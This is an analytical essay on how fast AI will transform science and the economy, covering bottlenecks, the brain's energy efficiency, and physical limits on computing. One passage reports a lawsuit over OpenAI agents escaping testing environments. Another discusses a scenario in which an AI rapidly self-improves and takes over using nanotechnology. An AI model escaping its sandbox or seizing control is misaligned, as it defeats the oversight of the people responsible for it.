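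In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restate the position and announce a research organisation to study it. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. They find few people who take both seriously, so they call that part of the chart the "missing quadrant".

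Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases soon. Others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. Kapoor and colleagues agree with this reply, but argue that one should also ask whether trials themselves could be faster, for instance through tests on computer models of the body. A forecaster who follows them can't treat the length of a trial as fixed, since regulators could shorten it.

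### What one slow step does to the whole

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the arithmetic of bottlenecks in 1967, in an argument about how much a program gains from additional processors. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose people spend 90 days of a 100-day laboratory project on planning and analysis, and 10 days waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes the planning and analysis infinitely fast, the project still takes 10 days, which is ten times faster. An AI that works a hundred times as fast as people would already make the project 9.2 times faster, so more speed would add little. If the waiting instead takes 90 days and the planning and analysis take 10, even an infinitely fast AI makes the project only 1.1 times faster.

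The formula's result therefore depends heavily on a share that varies by field and that few people have measured. A bottleneck also doesn't necessarily mean that little will change. If a bottleneck limited researchers to ten times the usual speed, they would still get through a century of work in ten years.

It also assumes that the work stays the same, but the work can change. A laboratory can run many projects at once and finish more of them each year, even though each still takes ten days. Better planning can also make each slow step more productive. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI chose candidates well enough that five in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many approved drugs, although no trial would be shorter.

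### Amodei's five limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar analysis in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows an idea from economics, the marginal return to a resource, which is how much one more unit of it adds. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei asks what would run short in the same way if the world had millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He names five factors:

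| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Does he expect intelligence to find a way around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | Partly, for example by replacing animal experiments with faster laboratory methods |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories | Partly, for example by helping to build a bigger accelerator |
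| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Hardly at all for chaotic systems, but new tools can make biology easier to understand |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Partly, for example by improving the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

He expects these factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time, but apart from physical laws, he does not say definitively which of them will remain limits.

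Greater intelligence barely helps with some tasks, such as predicting chaotic systems like the weather. If small errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days, and better reasoning cannot replace the missing precision.

Amodei is more hopeful about biology. He estimates that about one major new tool or technique appears each year, such as a better microscope or a way to edit genes, and that these arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could find them at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which points to skill more than luck, and many discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years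 to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel.

Amodei's examples are all discoveries that worked, which weakens this reasoning. CRISPR looks overdue now, but in 1990 it was one of many odd findings about bacteria, and a researcher would have had to test a lot of them to learn which one mattered. Greater intelligence would shorten that search by an unknown amount.

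Kapoor and colleagues link to Amodei's essay as an example of technological determinism, which they say often ignores bottlenecks. That is unfair to the essay, in which Amodei explicitly rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world at once. The two sides agree on most of the obstacles but disagree about how long they will last. Amodei writes about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

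### Evidence from AI research

AI research is a favourable case for rapid automation because it needs no clinical trials and most of its experiments run on computers. So any bottlenecks in AI research would probably be worse in fields like medicine.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that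 runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not reflect ability alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

Amdahl's formula gives a rough estimate of how much these success rates could speed up the work. Suppose that all tasks take equally long, that agents finish their successful ones instantly, and that people do the rest at their old speed. At a success rate of 23 percent, the work goes 1.3 times as fast. At 46 percent it goes 1.9 times as fast, and at 92 percent it would go 12.5 times as fast. These figures are too high for OpenAI's research as a whole, since they count only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Even so, automation has modest effects while bottlenecks remain, and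 most of the acceleration comes when the last few disappear, so modest effects today are weak evidence that later effects will be modest too.

Progress at Anthropic also seems to have sped up less than its staff's work. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses an evaluation of the company by METR, the organisation that measured the growing length of the software tasks AI can complete. The pace of progress in AI capabilities had doubled in a year, while staff informally reported that AI tools made them twelve times as productive. O'Shei attributes the gap to the computing time, electricity and clean data still needed to test new ideas. By Amdahl's formula, the two figures are compatible if staff work had taken up about 55 percent of research time before the speedup and the rest got no faster.

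The staff may also have overestimated their gains. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. METR noted that the public version of its Anthropic report left out most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily choose between the explanations. A survey in OpenAI's report partly supports O'Shei. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. If researchers would give up a larger share of staff than of computing power, computing power is probably the scarcer resource.

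Another possible bottleneck is judging work that has no clear right answer. Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The test covers only the models available at the time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer ones.

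In other sciences, AI so far helps most with desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all have ties to OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The paper warns that gains in some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain slow. Still, 98 percent of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

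### Whether bottlenecks last

People who expect rapid change reply that AI can remove the bottlenecks too. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that present judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter. A reader in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues more cautiously that AI could put many times more thought into a problem than humanity has ever put into any subject, and doesn't see how anyone can be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks can't be bypassed.

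This is a good reason not to treat a bottleneck as permanent. But a forecast for a particular year has to allow time for someone to find a shortcut and, often, to build equipment or persuade a regulator before using it. For example, researchers can shorten a ten-year study of whether a drug prevents dementia only if they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result, and they would normally need long studies to confirm that it does.

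Like Vinding's argument about economic growth, this view is much more about AI's effects than its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. So, apart from irreducible error in certain tasks, the argument is mainly a reason to forecast later dates for outcomes that require hospitals, firms or governments to change.

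Some effects need no such change. A hospital must approve a new AI tool before using it, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without anyone's approval. An AI system can also cause harm before anyone has adopted it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to EconoTimes, its agents had escaped from testing environments. Slow institutions may therefore delay AI's benefits more than its dangers.

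### Studying one technology at a time

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because of their different beliefs about how technology changes, not because of technical facts. Much of the dispute over bottlenecks fits that description, since neither side has worked out how long the slow steps would take in many actual cases.

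Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes using limits on technological trajectories to constrain forecasts. It argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Its method is to define one technology precisely, make explicit assumptions about the number, speed and abilities of the AI workers, and estimate how long they would need to build it. An analyst can vary the assumptions to find the bottleneck. If AI workers who think a hundred times as fast would finish hardly any sooner, the bottleneck is the physical work.

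Epoch AI knows of only one public example, a simple solar power system that the researcher Damon Binder designed for an economy with plenty of robot labour. He found that its capacity could double within weeks. Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so Binder's result depends on a design that needs far less energy to build.

There are older precedents for calculations of this kind without the AI. In 1903 the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how much of a rocket must be fuel:

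launch mass / final mass = e^(v / u)

Here v is the speed the rocket must gain, u is the speed at which its exhaust leaves, and e is about 2.718. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen and oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres a second, so a single-stage rocket needs a launch mass of about 8.5 kilograms for each kilogram that reaches orbit. Gunpowder produces exhaust at about 0.8 kilometres a second, so the same rocket would need more than 100,000 kilograms. The equation ruled out gunpowder and left hydrogen and oxygen possible 41 years before any rocket reached space, but it could not have been used to predict that date. Epoch AI admits that it chose its successful examples to make the point, and that a list of failed attempts might look much less encouraging.

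Critics also object that nobody can predict what a superintelligent machine would do. Epoch AI responds by analyzing weaker AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If a billion of these could develop some technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But if they could not, smarter AIs still might, by finding a method that the analyst missed. The analyst can firmly rule out a technology only if the obstacle is something no amount of intelligence can change, such as the exhaust speed of gunpowder.

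## Whether living things are already near the physical limits

The programmer Jacob Cannell thinks that thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, sets a limit not far above the human brain. His *Brain Efficiency* (2022) compares two cases. If the brain were six orders of magnitude below the practical limits on energy efficiency, hardware could go on improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and AI systems that took over the work might make those gains much faster. If evolution has already brought the brain near those limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, which makes a sudden leap less likely.

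### Cannell's argument

Cannell holds that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, meaning those that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Rudi Schuech and colleagues found an example in 2019, when they modelled the shapes of swimming bacteria. They scored each shape on how efficiently it swims, how well it can follow a chemical trail and how easily a cell can build it. Nearly all the real species they examined had Pareto-optimal shapes. These shapes still differed a lot, because long straight rods follow chemicals well but swim slowly, while curved ones swim faster.

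Cannell's main examples are cells, eyes and brains. The eye also shows that an apparent flaw can be useful. In vertebrates, the nerves sit in front of the light-detecting cells, which leaves room inside the eye for cells that compress the image, so a thin nerve can carry it to the brain. The saving in space matters most in small eyes. In large ones, the octopus's layout, with the nerves behind, may be better.

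Cannell estimates the least power that a computer of the brain's size and kind would need. He starts from Landauer's limit and argues that this much energy is enough only for a switch that is wrong half the time. A switch that fails once in a hundred times needs about five times as much energy, and a very reliable one about 50 times as much. He then treats a wire as a row of switches, each about a millionth of a millimetre long, and each using this energy to pass a bit along. On that basis, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.

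The synapses, where nerve cells pass signals to each other, need about as much power as the wiring. Cannell assumes that a synapse does something like multiplying two 8-bit numbers whenever a signal arrives. It uses a flow of charged particles to do this, and needs about 100,000 of them to be that precise despite the noise. The minimum for wiring and synapses together is 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, 5 to 50 times the minimum, and concludes that the brain is within roughly one order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

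He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Nerve cells work about a million times more slowly than the transistors in a chip. A brain that ran at a chip's speed, with all its synapses active, would need about 10 million watts and get hotter than the surface of the Sun.

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the brain was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because nerve cells have to pump thousands of charged particles in and out after every signal. Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that the brain is efficient, so an AI about as capable as a person could not make itself vastly more efficient just by rewriting its own program. He made a similar argument about nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. Cells already copy their DNA with close to the least possible energy,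 he argued, so even a superintelligence could not build replicators that use much less.

Both conclusions are compatible with powerful AI. Cannell expects machines to surpass people and thinks the world could eventually power up to a trillion brain-scale AI systems. He also accepts that an AI could kill much of humanity with an engineered virus. He argues mainly against a scenario in which one AI improves itself enormously within days and then uses nanotechnology to take over.

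### Laws of physics or limits of engineering

The most direct rebuttal is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a forum user called DaemonicSigil. It challenges all three of Cannell's steps. A reliable switch does need more energy to hold a bit, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so the unavoidable loss is still Landauer's minimum. Moving a bit requires no energy in principle, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with noisy flows of particles. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital multiplication needs to erase at most 16. Cannell's version uses about 300,000 times Landauer's minimum, which is nearly 20,000 times the minimum energy for erasing 16 bits.

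Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit as heat, as brains do. Reversible computers, which would recover that energy, may never be practical, and hardly anyone is working on them. When another reader objected that "near thermodynamic limits" suggests a much stronger claim, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

Cannell's model of wires also had problems. He had proposed about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit per millimetre as a lower bound for an ordinary wire. A forum user called spxtr tested this against the published specifications of a commercial coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of the cable, 0.094 watts come out, and in theory the cable can then carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times lower than Cannell's bound. The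 physicist Steven Byrnes explained that the model fails for short wires because, when the voltage at one end rises, the whole wire rises with it almost at once, without a chain of tiny switches copying the bit from one to the next.

Byrnes, spxtr and DaemonicSigil were three of the four winners of a prize that Cannell helped to fund for the best technical arguments in this debate. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, reported becoming "much more skeptical" of them. The organiser thought the model of wires was probably invalid but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

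The critics are right about the physics. However, a thick coaxial cable would not fit on a chip, and spxtr agreed that real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre for good engineering reasons. Cannell may therefore have found a reachable limit for machines built roughly as they are now, but engineers can get past that kind of limit with a new type of wire or switch.

### How far cells and neurons are from Landauer's limit

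Cannell's claim about cells holds up better than his claim about the brain. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range*, calculated the least energy a cell could use to build a protein. The ribosome, which makes proteins, adds one building block at a time and must choose the right one of 20 kinds. Landauer's reasoning gives a minimum of kT ln 20 for each choice, or 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A real ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, which together release 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 26 times the minimum.

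The minimum energy for copying DNA is lower, at kT ln 4 per building block, because DNA has only four kinds of building block. Cells use 12 ATP on each building block, 165 times the minimum. Both ratios depend on what the calculation includes. They fall to about 16 if it treats every building block as a separate object, even when two are of the same kind, because this raises the minimum.

Cells thus use one or two orders of magnitude more energy than the physical minimum on these tasks. Part of the extra energy probably makes them faster and more accurate, since a process reaches Landauer's minimum only if it runs extremely slowly. Kempes and colleagues add that evolution, or a different origin of life, might have found a process that uses less energy. Their figures support Cannell on the energy needed to copy DNA. They have little bearing on nanotechnology built for other tasks, because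 a machine made of stronger materials could be far more useful, or more dangerous, than a cell without using less energy to copy anything.

Nerve cells are much further from the limit. Kempes and colleagues cite an estimate that synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times Landauer's minimum. The best-known measurements come from blowfly eyes, for which Simon Laughlin and colleagues worked out in 1998 how much energy each bit of visual information takes. *Brain activity and cognition* gives their result as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules and equates this with 10,000 ATP, but 10,000 ATP release only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The original study gave 10,000 ATP per bit sent across one synapse, which is about 300,000 times Landauer's minimum, and a million to ten million ATP per bit for the signals of a whole cell, which is about 30 million to 300 million times the minimum. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is at the low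 end of these estimates.

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, put the gap between a human neuron's energy use and the physical limit at a factor of 10⁸. But they also argue that the neuron's design is optimal once one accounts for its other requirements, especially the need to send signals over long distances. They estimated that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses over 20 times as much energy for communication as for computation, and raised this to 35 times in the final version of the paper, published in 2021. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 percent of the excess energy use to communication, and predicted that one part of a neuron's computation runs close to the physical limit. How efficient a neuron appears therefore depends on which of its requirements one takes into account.

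The number of bits matters just as much. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, reached almost the opposite result from Levy and Calvert. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in spheres and assumed that the brain stores information in the exact timing of repeating patterns of signals. Scaled up to a whole brain, their model implies a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so they rate it 79 percent efficient.

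Ma and Guo's limit of 2.37 watts corresponds to about 8 × 10²⁰ erasures a second, or nine billion for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Levy and Calvert estimated a little over seven bits a second per neuron. This difference of nine orders of magnitude is more than enough to explain why Ma and Guo find the brain almost perfectly efficient while Levy and Calvert find that it uses 10⁸ times too much energy. Ma and Guo's count is hard to believe, since a neuron sends at most a few hundred signals a second. They call their limit a rough reference, yet they treat its closeness to the brain's real power as support for their model. That inference assumes the brain should be near the limit.

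The physicist David Wolpert, who worked with Kempes, takes a more cautious view in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). Because the brain uses so much energy, he presumes evolution has made it highly efficient. But he says scientists are "basically clueless" about how it computes and so cannot yet state the problem precisely.

### Photosynthesis

Everyone agrees on the energy input for plants, but not on what to count as the output. One of Cannell's critics cited photosynthesis as a case where evolution is about one order of magnitude behind engineers. The best laboratory solar cells turn 39 percent of the energy in sunlight into electricity, and splitting water with that electricity can store up to 95 percent of it as hydrogen, so the two steps together can turn about 37 percent of the energy in sunlight into fuel. Cannell replied that plants do nearly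 as well if their output is measured at an earlier stage of the process.

A plant can use about 53 percent of the energy in sunlight, because the rest is at the wrong wavelengths. The leaf absorbs 70 percent of that, and its chemistry captures 76 percent of what it absorbs. That leaves 28 percent of the original energy, stored in ATP and a similar molecule. When the plant uses these molecules to make sugar, about a third of their energy ends up in the sugar, some of which the plant then uses to stay alive.

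| What counts as the output | Plant's efficiency | Lead of the solar cell with electrolysis |
|---|---|---|
| ATP and a similar molecule | 28% | 1.3 times |
| Sugar | 9% | 4 times |
| Energy in a harvested crop | 3–6% | 6–12 times |

Most crops in real fields do worse than even the figure in the last row, partly because a leaf in full sun may have to discard up to 80 percent of the light it absorbs to avoid damage. The comparison also depends on the choice of machine. An ordinary solar panel with a typical electrolyser achieves about 14 percent, which is half the plant's figure for ATP but still more than its figure for sugar.

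ATP is a poor choice for this comparison because a cell uses it up almost at once, whereas hydrogen can stay in a tank for months. Sugar can also be stored, so it is the closest match, and by that measure the best machines lead by 0.6 orders of magnitude. In theory, a solar cell with unlimited layers could turn about 68 percent of ordinary sunlight into electricity. Plants are 0.4 orders of magnitude below that limit when measured by ATP, and more than one order of magnitude below it when measured by crops.

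Evolution may not have found the best plant, either. A biotechnology company has made poplar trees grow faster in indoor trials by giving them genes from pumpkins and green algae. Cannell could answer that the modified trees may do worse in some other way outdoors, which would mean ordinary poplars are still Pareto-optimal. This kind of answer is always possible, because the original design might be better on some other measure. That makes the claim of Pareto-optimality hard to refute, but also less useful for predicting what engineers can achieve.

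### Flight

The research group AI Impacts began a project to compare evolution and engineering across many problems, from swimming to storing energy. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists what the project hoped to learn, such as how long engineers take to go from half of nature's performance to double. The part on flight, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), covers two animals and ten machines. It uses two measures: how far a flyer gets on a given amount of energy, and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass. These are the middle estimates for five of the twelve:

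| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model plane that crossed the Atlantic | 0.12 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Machines do about 50 times better on the first measure, and animals about 200 times better on the second. The butterfly leads because, at about 0.6 grams, it needs very little energy to travel. Once mass is included, it does only a third as well as the Boeing.

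In the original comparison, which did not include the Zephyr, the albatross beat the best machine, the Boeing, by 1.7 to 7.7 times on the first measure, and the butterfly beat the best machine by about 11,000 times on the second. *Flights of wonder*, which announced the results, reported that "Evolution mostly won". AI Impacts added the Zephyr in October 2022 because it stood out as very efficient. Its addition reversed the first result and cut the butterfly's lead on the second measure to a fiftieth of its original size.

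The Zephyr's score is too high to include all the energy it uses. An aircraft in level flight must overcome air resistance, which even for the best gliders is about a seventieth of their weight. With a perfect motor, such a glider would score about 7 on the first measure, and the Zephyr's score is 16 times higher. Unless the figure is a mistake, it must leave out most of the sunlight that drives the propellers. AI Impacts did not count energy that flyers collect during flight, which also raises the albatross's score, because the bird takes much of its energy from the wind. If the Zephyr's air resistance were a thirtieth of its weight and its motors were 70 percent efficient, counting all the energy it uses would give it a score of about 2, almost level with the albatross.

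AI Impacts regards the study as weak evidence about what evolution or engineers could achieve, because it has few examples and none of them evolved or was designed purely to do well on these two measures. The study is better evidence that such comparisons are fragile. Christiano's table of machines and organs has even fewer cases for each task, so adding one unusual machine could change many of its rows just as much.

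### Optimal for what, and made of what

A design is Pareto-optimal only for a particular set of goals and materials. The bacteria that Schuech and colleagues studied must be built from limited resources. Someone who grew them in a tank with unlimited food could ignore that limit and pick the shape best suited to following chemicals. Similarly, a brain has to run on food, fit in a skull and stay below the temperature at which its proteins break down. Evolution may have found nearly the best brain under these conditions, but a data centre operates under different ones.

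A person who takes two minutes to multiply two seven-digit numbers on paper uses about 2,400 joules of brain energy. An H100 chip does the same multiplication with about 10⁻¹¹ joules, more than 14 orders of magnitude less. Cannell concedes in a footnote that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks like this, and limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. Much of the work that companies want from AI, such as writing software, is also recent in evolutionary terms, and nobody has measured how close the brain comes to the best possible performance at it.

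Energy efficiency also matters less to a machine's builders than it did to our ancestors. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that a superintelligence could make "a brain the size of a factory". A machine that needed 10,000 times the brain's power to do a person's work would draw 200 kilowatts. At the 5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Christiano assumed, its electricity would cost $10 an hour, less than many people earn. Cannell agrees that energy will not hold back the first AI systems to match people, though he expects it to become a larger share of their cost. If he is right about hardware, the brain's efficiency limits how cheaply and how fast AI can grow beyond human level, because growth would require more chips and power stations, but it does not limit how capable AI can become.

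Better algorithms could also make an AI more capable on the same hardware, as a reader of *Brain Efficiency* objected. Cannell thinks the brain's algorithms are close to optimal too, but calls this argument "softer and less quantitative". His best evidence is that people recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of nerve cells to the next. But animals have depended on sight for more than 500 million years, while language is probably less than two million years old and written mathematics only a few thousand. Even if vision is almost optimal, the abilities that people use in science and engineering have had far less time to evolve.

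## How far computing and algorithms are from their limits

Even if the brain is close to the best design for its size and fuel, AI can improve in ways that a brain can't, because developers can use more efficient chips, build more of them and write better software. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates how much each of these could still add, in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Forethought describes the estimate as rough, and it excludes regulation and other human obstacles.

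| Source of improvement | Estimated headroom |
|---|---|
| More efficient chips, designed much as they are now | 2 OOMs |
| More efficient chips, down to Landauer's limit | 6 OOMs |
| More chips, powered by sunlight that reaches Earth | 5 OOMs |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | 14 OOMs |
| Better software | 12 OOMs |

With chips at Landauer's limit, the total is 23 orders of magnitude using energy on Earth and 32 using the whole Sun. These totals mix physical constants with guesses, and most of the guesswork is in the software figure.

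### Chips

At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought estimates that each FLOP erases about ten bits. An operation on two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits of input into 8 bits of output, which erases 8, and Forethought adds about two for intermediate steps. A chip at the limit could therefore do 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought assumes that current chips do about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

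The figure for current chips was too high for early 2025, when Nvidia's widely used H100 could do about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule with 8-bit numbers. It is about right for 2026, since Nvidia's Rubin can do a little over 8 × 10¹². Programs rarely use a chip's full speed, and if they use 40 percent of it, as Christiano assumed, the room for improvement is half an order of magnitude larger. Errors of this size matter little in an estimate of 6 orders of magnitude.

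The number of erasures per FLOP matters more. Each operation must erase at least about ten bits, but an ordinary circuit erases bits at almost every step. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers has roughly 300 simple logic gates. If each gate erases one bit, the multiplication erases 300 bits instead of ten, and the headroom shrinks by 1.5 OOMs. Cannell's figure for a very reliable switch, about 50 times Landauer's minimum, would remove another 1.7 OOMs unless the machine could recover that energy. A conventional chip might then have only about 3 OOMs left, not much more than the 2.3 OOMs (200-fold) that Epoch AI thought possible within the current chip paradigm, an estimate that Forethought adopts.

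Wires are another obstacle, because moving data along them takes energy that Landauer's limit does not include. A chip that does 10¹³ FLOP per joule uses 100 femtojoules per operation. Moving one 8-bit number a single millimetre takes 80 femtojoules, assuming 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, the low end of the range for real chips. Designers reduce this data movement by reusing each number many times once it arrives, but a chip a thousand times as efficient would need much better wires as well as better switches.

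Cooling the chip does not help much either. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a chip at 3 degrees above absolute zero could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. But pumping the heat out of the cold chip would use up all the energy saved, even with a perfect refrigerator. Only a computer somewhere already cold, such as deep space, could keep the saving.

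### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost the information about which pair it was.

A reversible gate keeps that information. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which pass through unchanged. Running the gate again restores the original inputs. Because the gate loses no information, Landauer's argument sets no minimum on the heat it releases.

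A program built from such gates accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them would use up the energy it had saved. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. The computer computes the answer, copies it, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state. Suppose a language model does 10¹² FLOP to choose the next word from a list of 100,000. By Forethought's count, a perfect conventional chip would erase 10¹³ bits. The choice of word contains only about 17 bits, so a perfect reversible computer could use almost 12 orders of magnitude less energy.

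Real machines would save far less. Reversible circuits waste little energy only when they run slowly. In simple designs, running ten times as slowly cuts the loss per operation to a tenth, but finishing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many chips, and running each computation backwards roughly doubles the work. Correcting random errors also erases bits. Engineers have built small test circuits that recover part of their energy, but nothing that competes with an ordinary AI chip. Forethought mentions reversible computing as a possible way past its 6 OOMs but sensibly leaves it out of the total. Even so, those 6 OOMs are a physical limit only for computing that erases information.

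### More chips

Forethought estimates how many chips the world could run from the energy available to power them. In early 2025, data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of that, or 0.1 to 0.3 percent of all electricity. A hundredfold increase would raise AI's share of all electricity to 10 to 30 percent. Forethought also estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these two increases would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5. Collecting all the Sun's light would add a further billionfold, or 9 orders of magnitude.

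The last of these figures is reliable as a physical limit because physicists know how much energy the Sun gives off, but how much of that energy anyone could use is a guess. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and Earth receives about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight, so a 3,000-fold increase in energy use would take about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, including the oceans. The calculation also assumes that factories and raw materials could keep up. It is good evidence that energy does not cap AI anywhere near its present scale, but the upper part of the range has no bearing on a forecast for the next few decades.

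### Software and the brain

No physical constant sets a limit for software, so Forethought uses the brain as its reference. Like Cotra, it puts a lifetime of human learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP. If each FLOP in the model were as useful as one in the brain, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for at least 5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 for ways of learning better than people do, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

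GPT-6 Astra was trained with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what Forethought assumed, according to Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's figures. The training compute of OpenAI's models had stopped growing in regular steps. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* suggests that market pressure left OpenAI too little time for a larger GPT-5 run. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the largest known run before GPT-6, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the record less than doubled in 14 months. The true record may be higher, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest. Many of the available figures are estimates based on details such as a company's hardware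 and how it was used, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

With the actual figure for GPT-6, the gap between the model and human learning falls from 5 OOMs to 3, and the midpoint for software falls from 12 to 10. This correction assumes that GPT-6 is about as capable as Forethought expected. If it is less capable, a model that matched a human expert would need more training, and the gap would be wider. Estimates of the brain's compute add as much uncertainty. With Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, 30 years of human learning could take from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap could be from 1 to 5 OOMs.

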